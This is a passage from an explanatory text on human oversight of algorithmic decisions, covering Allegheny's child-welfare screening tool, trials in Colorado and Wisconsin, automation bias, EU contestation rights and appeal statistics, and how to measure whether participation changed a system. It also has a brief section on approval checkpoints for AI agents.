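In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports about children the county should investigate. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse, but staff have discretion over other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which searches county records and scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the tool marked the investigation as "mandatory", although a supervisor could still approve closing the case.

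For a time, a technical fault gave the tool wrong information about some families, often a zero in place of the value in their records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to find out whether staff followed wrong scores. For 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, they compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the tool should have shown.

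Staff responded to the tool by investigating more of the high-risk reports, though the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45 per cent. After the launch, they investigated 71 per cent of the cases the tool marked mandatory, up from 58 per cent of the earlier cases it would have marked that way. They followed the tool less often when it was wrong, investigating 66 per cent of all cases marked mandatory but only 57 per cent of those that the fault had wrongly marked.

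Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores should have been higher and to 15 per cent of the others. This is good evidence that staff chose well, because the investigators who visit families never see the score.

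The study doesn't show that staff could predict harm better than a working tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues defined a wrong score as one that differed from what the tool would have calculated with correct data, which staff could look up. Staff also made up for many of the wrong scores without discovering the fault that caused them. The researchers suggest that staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the data it used, but might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

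### Racial disparities with and without staff discretion

In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and others compared the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. After the county sent them corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table shows the share of children in discretionary reports whose cases the county investigated, and the share whose cases it would have investigated if it had followed the tool alone.

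| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Part of the difference arises because more children of both races would have faced an investigation under the tool alone. But the relative gap would also have been wider, with Black children 36 per cent more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16 per cent when staff used the tool.

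The corrected data also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it. The original figures were 51.0 per cent for the tool and 46.5 per cent for staff. The new ones were 48.4 and 50.4 per cent, and the researchers withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. They also point out that staff weren't trying to predict the outcomes used to measure accuracy. A caseworker may investigate because a child needs help now, even if a court is unlikely to remove the child later.

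Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", since the county never meant to use the tool without staff. They instead compared decisions before and after the launch. Among children with the same score, the racial gap in investigations shrank by 2.7 percentage points, or 46 per cent. Two of the three researchers had helped build the tool. Their result is compatible with the table, because staff may have limited the tool's disparities while the tool reduced some of the disparities in staff decisions. But the overall gap in the table barely changed after the launch, so the main benefit of staff discretion was probably that it kept the tool from widening the gap.

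Both the fault and Cheng's comparison concern the tool's first version, which the county replaced in November 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). A county-commissioned evaluation of a later version estimated that the racial gap in investigations had shrunk by 32 per cent. The summary in Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) does not mark this change as statistically significant.

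The county has also changed what staff see. Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's human services department, reported that the software now preselects "investigate" for scores of 18 to 20 if the household includes a child under 16. It preselects "don't investigate" for scores of 1 to 12 if every child is at least seven. In both cases it hides the score. Supervisors can change either default and regularly do. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* presents the tool as still in use.

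### Two randomised trials

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) gives stronger evidence that a tool can help staff who are free to ignore it. In its trial in a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decided which of 4,681 reported families to investigate. For some of these families, chosen at random, the team could consult a score similar to Allegheny's. Teams consulted it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

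Children in families for which the score was available had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families. The teams investigated about the same share of both groups, and teams with the score did not simply investigate more high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some work in piecing together a family's history, so they could consider whether the family's circumstances had changed. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

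Teams with the score also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable increase in harm to these children. The tool may therefore have corrected some of the staff's own bias, but Black children made up only 4 per cent of the sample. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, though none of these changes was statistically significant on its own.

The trial didn't include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills used a model to estimate how such a group would have done, and concluded that staff with the score probably did better than the score alone would have. This evidence for discretion is therefore less direct than the evidence that injuries fell, which came from the trial itself.

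*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found less benefit in a Wisconsin court. A judge decided whether people under arrest should pay cash bail or go free on a promise to return. The judge saw a recommendation calculated from the person's age and criminal history in 948 randomly chosen cases, and saw no recommendation in another 943.

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent. The judge still rejected 162 of 335 recommendations for cash bail and 70 of 613 for release without it. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. But following them every time would have led to more errors in predicting who would miss a court date or commit a violent crime, mainly by requiring bail unnecessarily.

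A judge who sees a recommendation can do better or worse than it only by overruling it, so this judge's overrides must have fixed more of those errors than they created. The court therefore benefited from keeping the judge's discretion. But the judge did just as well without any recommendation, so adding the algorithm had no measurable benefit. These were interim results for a single judge, and other judges might do better or worse.

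### When staff make things worse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research in which people mostly overruled algorithms badly. The review includes online experiments by Green and Yiling Chen in which members of the public used a risk score to make simulated pretrial decisions. They had trouble judging how accurate the score was, usually departed from it in the wrong cases, and showed racial bias in how they used it. In a later study, seeing a score led people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. A judge might likewise start to neglect what detention would do to a defendant's job or family.

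Laypeople in an experiment may behave differently from trained staff, but judges have made similar mistakes. Green cites evidence that judges in several US jurisdictions often overruled recommendations to release people, which increased detention. De-Arteaga and colleagues recount that judges in Kentucky overruled low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Racial disparities grew after the scores were introduced, partly because judges used their discretion in discriminatory ways.

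People can also overrule a system too rarely. *Automation bias* leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, an operator misses a problem because the system gave no warning, as when a pilot relies on cockpit alerts and stops watching the instruments. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. The students who submitted AI-drafted audit reports unedited may have shown the same bias.

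Warning people about automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Green cites studies in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Having the system explain its recommendations can make the bias worse, because people may trust a wrong recommendation more when it comes with a plausible reason.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to dismiss a useful system after seeing it make mistakes. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) describes a milder response, based on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match the score. These criticisms are reasonable,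 but they apply to almost any score, so they don't help a caseworker decide which scores to overrule.

### What good overrides depend on

The most important difference between these cases is probably whether staff have relevant information that the system lacks. Allegheny's hotline staff hear what the caller says and can search the original records, while the tool uses only the records. A police officer checking a facial match may have little besides the two pictures the system compared. A judge who sees a defendant in person learns things that the risk score leaves out, but some of them, such as the defendant's race, are not relevant to the decision.

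Staff also need time to use what they know. Allegheny's staff together make more than 80 screening decisions a day, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think having time to inspect the records helped the staff resist wrong scores. These staff had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. New recruits who have always had a score may never develop that skill, so the county can't assume they will catch errors as well as their predecessors.

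Feedback would show staff which of their overrides were right. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Allegheny's hotline staff did not learn what happened to families after the screening decision, except in rare cases when a child died. They could still notice a score that didn't match the records, but they had little chance to learn whether their hunches were right. An agency could tell each caseworker what happened after her overrides, though it would learn much less about families it did not investigate. It could also collect the reasons staff give for overruling the tool. If many of them wrote that it had missed a family's history, a developer might find a fault like the one in the first version.

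Pressure to comply can keep staff from using their knowledge. Caseworkers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" investigation but not to accept one. This might make sense if the county considers missed neglect much worse than a needless investigation. But according to Allegheny County DHS, some staff told Anna Kawakami and other researchers that they felt pressed to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also didn't know which facts the tool used and thought the county discounted their feedback. The county says comments from frontline staff have helped shape its screening policies. It could publish the resulting changes to show staff that their comments matter.

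### Laws that require human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can escape the rule by having someone approve every result. Others let staff make the final decision. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that staff can overrule the system, understand how it works, and avoid relying on it too heavily. Green argues that staff often can't provide the oversight these policies depend on. The policies therefore make bad systems look safe, in Green's view, and shift the blame for errors from the managers who bought the systems to the caseworkers who use them.

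For example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing people, as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. Green argues that if the court didn't trust the score on its own, it had little evidence for trusting it when a judge was involved.

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to explain publicly why it needs the algorithm, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get approval after public review. The Colorado trial could supply such evidence for its tool, but the Wisconsin trial would give a court little reason to adopt the bail recommendations. The rule is hard to apply to a new kind of tool, because the best evidence comes from using the tool on real cases. An agency could ask the public to approve a limited trial first and seek permission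 for general use only if the trial succeeds.

The European Union's AI Act is less demanding. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) explains that this oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain after other safeguards. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Having authority and support should help staff who fear the consequences of disagreeing with a system.

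According to the National Law Review, the delay that the European Commission proposed in 2025 took effect on 27 July 2026, so these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the law firm VdA.

An organisation can't prove that its oversight is effective just by counting overrides, because staff who overrule cases at random can have the same override rate as staff who correct errors. Green does cite guidance that treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that its decisions are really automated. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a better standard, that oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. To apply it, an organisation would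 have to check whether the overruled recommendations were wrong and look for errors that staff let through.

### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task over several steps, such as finding a file, editing it and sending it to a customer. Its user may be able to approve a step before the agent takes it, interrupt the agent while it works, or correct the result afterwards. Gaube and colleagues argue that agents need new forms of oversight because they act more independently and can fail in new ways. A user has to understand when something is going wrong and still be able to stop it. If she has to approve steps she can't understand, she may get the blame for harm she had no real chance to prevent.

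Asking for approval more often doesn't necessarily give the user more control. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests, one of which would permanently delete the wrong files. If the user has time to read only ten and picks them at random, she has a 20 per cent chance of seeing that request. If the agent asks only before the ten steps that can't be undone, she can read every request and is much more likely to stop the deletion.

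Requiring approval for some actions wouldn't catch every error. An agent might misread an instruction at the start and then take many harmless but useless steps, none of which requires approval. The user could prevent some of this by reviewing the plan before the agent begins and checking its work at a few points where she can still change course.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseeing individual outputs and monitoring a system over time. Users' rejections and corrections, like complaints about loan software, can reveal a recurring fault only if someone collects them and looks at them together.

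## Letting affected people contest decisions

A caseworker can spare a family an investigation by overruling a risk score, but the family can't make her do it. *Contestation* means that an affected person challenges a decision and someone has a duty to review it.

From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software temporarily suspended European drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud, such as a detour taken to raise the fare. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority found that the software made these decisions with no human involved, and that it permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. The authority fined Uber in August 2026, and Uber has appealed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, reports that Uber says suspensions were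 usually brief and that it never automated a permanent one.

To contest a suspension, a driver needs, in order, notice that software was involved, a reason she can dispute, a way to submit evidence, a reviewer who can change the decision, a remedy, and a way for repeated successful appeals to lead to changes in the software.

### Notice and reasons

A driver who can't log in knows that something has happened, but freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Taskrabbit may not. Search rankings and ratings influence who gets work on these sites, as Wang (2026) explains in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, and a freelancer's invitations can gradually decline without any single decision that she could challenge.

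People can hardly contest an algorithm's decision if nobody tells them that an agency used one, yet they may have no right to demand notice even when the agency has a duty to give it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation in North Carolina, where a state framework tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect but states that it creates no enforceable right. The paper also reports that a 2024 US federal memorandum required notice, a chance to opt out, human review and appeal. The White House later replaced it with M-25-21, which kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out.

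A driver contesting a decision also needs a reason specific enough to dispute. She can't answer "You broke our terms", but if she is told "You drove four kilometres further than necessary on 3 March", she can reply that the police had closed a bridge. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar standard in an Austrian case, in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after a credit check. The court held that the credit agency had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, which of her data it had used and how, and that giving her a formula would not be enough.

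People may receive accurate reasons for a decision and still have little to dispute. If a lender rejects an applicant because people with her employment history default more often, she probably can't show that the statistic is false. She can argue that the lender shouldn't use it, but many appeal bodies don't consider such arguments. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews decisions by social media companies, checks whether a company followed its own policies, not whether those policies are good.

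### Evidence, reviewers and remedies

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a successful appeal. In December 2025, a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude photograph. The nipples were blurred, as Facebook's rules required. The centre's reviewers looked at the photograph and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta, which owns Facebook, restored it in March 2026.

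Many appeals fail earlier because the reviewer never sees the evidence. A suspended user often can't open her account to copy the post that got her suspended, so the centre has to ask the platform for it. By March 2026 the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but had obtained the content and ruled on fewer than 150. When a platform sends nothing for 30 days, the centre may issue a "default decision" in the user's favour without examining her case, but the platform doesn't have to comply.

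A person reviewing an automated decision needs time, information that the software lacked, and the authority to change the decision. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that staff involvement in Uber's removal of several drivers was little more than symbolic. Uber's statement that people review permanent removals therefore doesn't establish whether drivers got a real review.

Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the 2025 reports of five European dispute bodies. In cases decided by one body, User Rights in Berlin, TikTok ended up handling the disputed content as recommended nearly 90 per cent of the time, and Meta about 13 per cent. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, but their stake in the system doesn't easily explain such a large difference between the companies. Late remedies can also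 be incomplete. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a dispute, and a driver who got her account back after that long would still have lost two months' income from it.

### When many people win the same appeal

Suppose software suspends 40 drivers for taking a detour, and they all show that they did so because the same bridge was closed. If the company only restores their accounts, the software will suspend the next driver who takes that route. To prevent this, staff would have to report the closure to someone with a duty to act on it. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use dispute bodies' written reasons to adjust their automated moderation and retrain moderators, but they present this as a benefit to platforms, not an obligation.

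Mushkani (2025), in *Collective Recourse for Generative Urban Visualizations*, proposes making the obligation explicit. The proposal concerns software that draws pictures of how a street might look after redevelopment. Residents report a recurring fault, such as pictures that leave out older people, and the city must have it fixed once the reports reach a certain score:

M = s × (1 − e^(−n/τ)) × r × q

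Here *s* is the severity of the harm, *n* the number of people reporting it, *r* how well they represent the population, and *q* the quality of their evidence. *s*, *r* and *q* run from 0 to 1, and τ controls how quickly additional reports stop making a difference. Suppose *s* is 0.8, *r* is 0.5, *q* is 0.6 and τ is 10. Reports from three people give a score of about 0.06, and reports from seven bring it just above 0.12, one of the thresholds Mushkani tried. Doubling the number of people from 30 to 60 raises the score only from 0.228 to 0.239, so a large campaign can't easily dominate.

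In a simulation with 240 reports, a threshold of 0.12 triggered fixes for 75 per cent of the problems that needed them, and 93 per cent of the fixes it triggered were necessary. The simulation determined which problems needed fixing, so these figures don't show how the method would work in a real city. The formula could also fail small groups. If wheelchair users send all the reports and the city sets *r* at 0.1 because they don't resemble the general population, the score cannot exceed 0.048, however many of them report. The city could avoid this by measuring instead how well the reporters represent the people affected by the fault.

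### Who can use which right

European law offers several rights to explanation and review, and each covers different people.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can require | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | No such decision, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under a contract or consent, a person must be able to get human review and contest the result | Applies since May 2018 |
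| AI Act, Article 86 | People seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Originally due in August 2026, but probably not usable until December 2027 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users of online platforms, including those whose reports a platform rejected | A free internal complaint, which software alone may not decide | Applies since February 2024 |
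| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | The same people | Review by a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding | Applies since February 2024 |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through apps such as Uber | Reasons, human review and, in some cases, correction or compensation | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 |

The date when Article 86 of the AI Act will take effect is uncertain because the article depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, which is in the part the EU postponed in 2026. The GDPR may also change, since the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 to state more clearly when a company may automate decisions. On 4 December 2026, the Commission also asked the public for evidence on how the Digital Services Act is working, including its complaint systems and dispute bodies, as The Brussels Times reports in *EU seeks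 public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

A person can easily be left unable to contest a decision under either of these rights. If a caseworker makes the final decision about a welfare application after seeing a score, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act can apply even when a person makes the decision, but it entitles the applicant only to an explanation. To have the decision changed, she would need another right, such as the ordinary right to appeal a welfare decision.

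The Platform Work Directive is more demanding. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or pay compensation if it can't. Workers' representatives also have a role, which includes being consulted before the platform changes its systems.

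But a directive generally gives workers no rights against a private company until their country writes it into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that all but four of the 27 member states missed the deadline to do so. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before it expired, and Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, adds Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The Commission can take late countries to court, and Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting a directive on whistleblowers. The risk of such penalties puts some pressure on governments, but it doesn't help riders who are suspended before their country adopts the law.

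### What the dispute figures show

Users who contest moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act mostly do so through the platforms' own complaint systems. In the law's first two years, they contested 165 million decisions this way, and the platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). Outside dispute bodies examined only about 1,800 cases in the first half of 2025, according to Agence Europe.

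The number of outside disputes has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026), the centre initially accepted more than 19,600 as eligible, and its reviewers could see the content in nearly 5,000 of its decisions. They overturned the platform's decision in 74 per cent of those. Cooperation was still poor, with Google providing two of the more than 850 pieces of content the centre requested.

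The centre's previous report covers April 2025 to March 2026, overlapping with the new one by six months. In that period, the centre overturned 59 per cent of the decisions it could review. Scams explain only part of the rise in the new report. The centre found violations in 86 per cent of just over 1,000 cases about suspected scams that platforms had left online. If those cases made up a fifth of the total, the overturn rate for the rest would still be about 71 per cent. Platforms may have become worse at moderation, or users better at choosing which decisions to challenge.

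The overturn rate also depends heavily on whether default decisions are counted. In the earlier period, the centre upheld 1,193 decisions, overturned 1,714 after looking at the content, and overturned 7,378 by default. Including the defaults would raise the overturn rate from 59 to 88 per cent. User Rights reports that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases in 2025, but in 72.1 per cent of those that received a full legal review. It had received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible.

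An overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed, not the share of decisions that were wrong. Suppose a platform makes 10,000 decisions, 100 people appeal, and 40 win. The overturn rate is 40 per cent. If the reviewers were right each time, 40 of the appealed decisions were wrong and 60 were correct. Nobody appealed the other 9,900, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.4 per cent, if all of those were correct, to 99.4 per cent, if all were wrong. People who didn't appeal may have agreed with the decision, not known they could appeal, or had no time.

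A platform with a lower overturn rate can even have more proven errors. If a second platform also made 10,000 decisions, and 1,000 people appealed and 100 won, its overturn rate would be 10 per cent, but 1 per cent of all its decisions would have been proven wrong. To estimate the errors among people who didn't appeal, each platform could review a random sample of their cases. If the first platform checked 500 of its 9,900 such cases and found 10 mistakes, it could estimate about 198 mistakes among the 9,900.

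How dispute bodies are paid may also affect the numbers. Eleven certified bodies now operate, all free to users, and the platform pays the fee whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this rewards bodies for handling many cases rather than handling them well. Sullivan leads an online safety industry association whose members have an interest in lower fees. But charging users would keep many of them from appealing, and charging platforms only when they lost would give the bodies a financial reason to rule against them. *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study for the European Commission, concludes that the system works but depends on better cooperation. It identifies problems with fees, eligibility, the exchange of information, how platforms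 tell users about the bodies, and platforms' compliance with decisions.

### Experiments on appeal design

In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested whether being listened to makes people value an appeal even if they lose. Their online experiment on unfavourable social media moderation decisions compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. None of the appeals made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

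Participants' written appeals suggest why. Many disputed the decision itself, but others objected to the platform moderating content at all, to its use of automation, or to its inconsistency. A reviewer who can only restore a post can't resolve those objections.

Two later studies were more encouraging. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, and they thought human review with participation was the fairest. When explaining why, they mentioned dignity and having someone understand their situation, as well as the chance of getting the result they wanted.

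In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a hypothetical loan decision. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight alone had an effect. This result fits the preference for participation in Lyons's study, since human oversight doesn't let applicants explain their circumstances if they can't talk to the reviewer.

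The setting might explain the different results. People who already believe that Facebook does whatever it wants may not trust any appeal that Facebook runs, while a loan applicant may expect a lender to correct a wrong income figure. But all three studies measured opinions, and a polite reviewer who rejects every appeal might improve opinions without correcting any mistakes. A company should therefore also check whether its appeal process finds errors.

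### Contesting decisions together

The investigation of Uber began when 171 French drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, which submitted their complaints to the French data protection authority. The French authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. An individual driver could have asked Uber to restore an account, but the collective complaint led to an investigation of how Uber made such decisions. The Dutch authority says that Uber has stopped the practices it found unlawful, but the fine came four years after the last of the incidents.

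Workers can also use a collective case to challenge the rule behind a decision. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. A rider who lost a few shifts might have blamed low demand, but the trade unions that brought the case challenged how the system treated every absence.

Drivers in the United Kingdom have pooled their data to check how an algorithm pays them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with drivers and union organisers and collected records of 1.5 million trips from 258 Uber drivers. They compared the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which varies fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip. After the change, drivers earned less and spent more time waiting for jobs, Uber kept a larger share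 of the fares, and differences in pay between drivers grew.

The study includes so many drivers' records that a few people's quiet months are unlikely to explain the result, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The drivers volunteered their data, and the researchers had no comparison group that stayed on the old pricing during the same months. If the drivers wanted to challenge the new system, Uber could respond to the study by releasing data on all its drivers.

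Workers can pool their records only if they can find one another and obtain those records. App workers rarely share a workplace, so the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give them a private channel for contacting one another and their representatives. Data protection law lets each worker request a copy of their data, but someone still has to combine files from hundreds of people, protect their privacy, and pay for the analysis.

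### When appeals burden the people harmed

People harmed by a system's mistake must do extra work to appeal it. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs a driver €100, and appealing would take six hours in which she could earn €12 an hour elsewhere. If she has a 40 per cent chance of getting the €100 back, the appeal would return €40 on average but cost her €72 in lost earnings. It would be sensible for her not to appeal, and the company might count her silence as agreement.

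Contesting a decision is also harder for some people than for others. Appeals Centre Europe accepts forms in seven languages, but Romanian is not one of them, so a Romanian speaker must write in a foreign language. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of the deactivated workers were later cleared of wrongdoing, but someone who lives on each day's earnings may not be able to wait for that.

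One argument for keeping appeals is that the affected person may be the only one who knows what went wrong. An audit of Uber's software would not reveal, for example, that a particular bridge was closed on 3 March. Abolishing appeals would save drivers work but leave many errors in place. A union or legal charity can take over some of that work, and a short form that requires only one relevant fact is much easier to complete than a general request for reconsideration.

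Companies could also bear more of the burden. The directive requires a person to decide on each suspension, so the first check comes before the worker loses income. For less serious accusations, such as a suspicious detour, the platform could let the worker continue until it has answered her appeal. It could hardly do that for a driver accused of assaulting a passenger, but it could decide that case within a day and pay for the lost time if the accusation proved false. Paying for lost time would also give the platform a financial reason to suspend fewer people by mistake.

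## Measuring whether participation made a difference

After a participation project, organisers often ask participants whether they found it worthwhile. Suppose a city's panel of welfare applicants spends three months on the model that scores applications, and 12 of its 15 members say afterwards that the model is fair. The city then knows what those members think, but not whether they changed the model, whether the model works better, or whether anyone outside the panel is now worse off.

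### Four outcomes

The table shows how the city could measure each outcome, with invented results.

| Outcome | How the city could measure it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What people feel | Survey panel members and other applicants separately | 12 of 15 members call the model fair, but only 40 of 100 other applicants do |
| Which decisions changed | Compare the design before and after the panel's advice | The city adopted 6 of 10 suggestions |
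| How the system performs | Check a sample of applications by hand | Needless investigations fell from 100 to 80 per 1,000 applications |
| Who is harmed | Count the same errors for each group | Among applicants who speak little Dutch, needless investigations rose from 100 to 150 per 1,000 |

All four results can be true at once. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 applications come from people who speak little Dutch, needless investigations of that group could rise from 10 to 15 while those of everyone else fall from 90 to 65. The total would fall from 100 to 80, and the panel may be pleased, especially if none of its members speaks little Dutch.

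The separate surveys matter because helping to build something can change how people see it, as may have happened with the food charity's participants.

### Recording what happened to each suggestion

To find out which decisions changed, the city can follow each suggestion from the meeting where someone made it to the version of the model that reflects it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suggestion | Late forms should not raise an applicant's score (panel meeting, 4 March) |
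| Importance | Members ranked it second of ten |
| Plan before the panel met | Any late form raises the score |
| Decision | The head of benefits accepted it in part on 20 March: forms up to 14 days late no longer count |
| Reason for the difference | Staff think longer delays are a useful warning |
| Change to the system | Version 1.3 |
| Effect | In a test on 1,000 old applications, 42 fewer people scored high enough for an investigation |
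| Still in force? | Yes, in December |

The developers need to write down their plan before the panel meets, or they may credit the panel with changes they would have made anyway. The last field is included because a later update can undo a change without anyone noticing.

The number of accepted suggestions is a poor measure of participants' influence. A city could accept nine requests about the wording of letters and reject the tenth, which was to stop the project. Amsterdam accepted a suggestion to drop age from its model but rejected one to stop building it, so a count would show one success out of two. If participants rank their suggestions before they hear the city's answers, outsiders can see whether it accepted the ones that mattered most to them.

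A high rate of agreement can also mean that participants had little to say. In a 1996 study, Kirsch and Beath interviewed 43 people from eight software projects and found three kinds of participation. Some users had only a minor role, some shared the work with developers, and some mostly went along with what the developers recommended. A record of who proposed each idea would distinguish the last two.

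### Comparing with a version made without participation

The record shows that the panel changed the model, but not whether the change improved it. To test that, the developers could also build the model they originally planned and compare the two. They should spend as much time and money on the original version as on the panel's, because a few extra months of testing might improve any model. Anthropic's experiment with public principles came close to this design, since its two language models differed only in the principles used to train them.

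The city can run both versions on the same 1,000 applications without acting on their recommendations. If the versions agree on 940, reviewers need to check only the other 60 to compare them. Suppose reviewers who don't know which version made which recommendation find the panel's version right in 36 cases and the original right in 24. The panel's version is then right 12 more times per 1,000 applications. But if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15 per cent of the time, so the city should check more applications before drawing a conclusion.

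When staff use the system themselves, a different comparison is needed. Suppose caseworkers who never joined the panel get 80 of 100 cases right with the original version and 83 with the panel's version, while caseworkers who sat on the panel get 88 right with the panel's version. The better design accounts for three of the eight extra correct cases. The other five reflect differences between panel members and other caseworkers. Members may have learned how the model works, tried harder with something they had helped to make, or been better caseworkers to begin with. The city could rule out the last explanation by choosing panel members at random from a group of volunteers and comparing them with the volunteers who weren't chosen.

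Even a very thorough test of this kind covers only one panel. To learn whether panels generally help, researchers would need to study many. If three of six cities, chosen at random, convened panels and the panels made no difference, those three cities would still have a 1 in 20 chance of getting the three best results.

### What surveys of business software found

Almost nobody has made such comparisons for algorithmic systems. The longest-running research concerns ordinary business software, such as accounting programs. Researchers usually surveyed people after a project and correlated how much users had taken part with how successful the system was.

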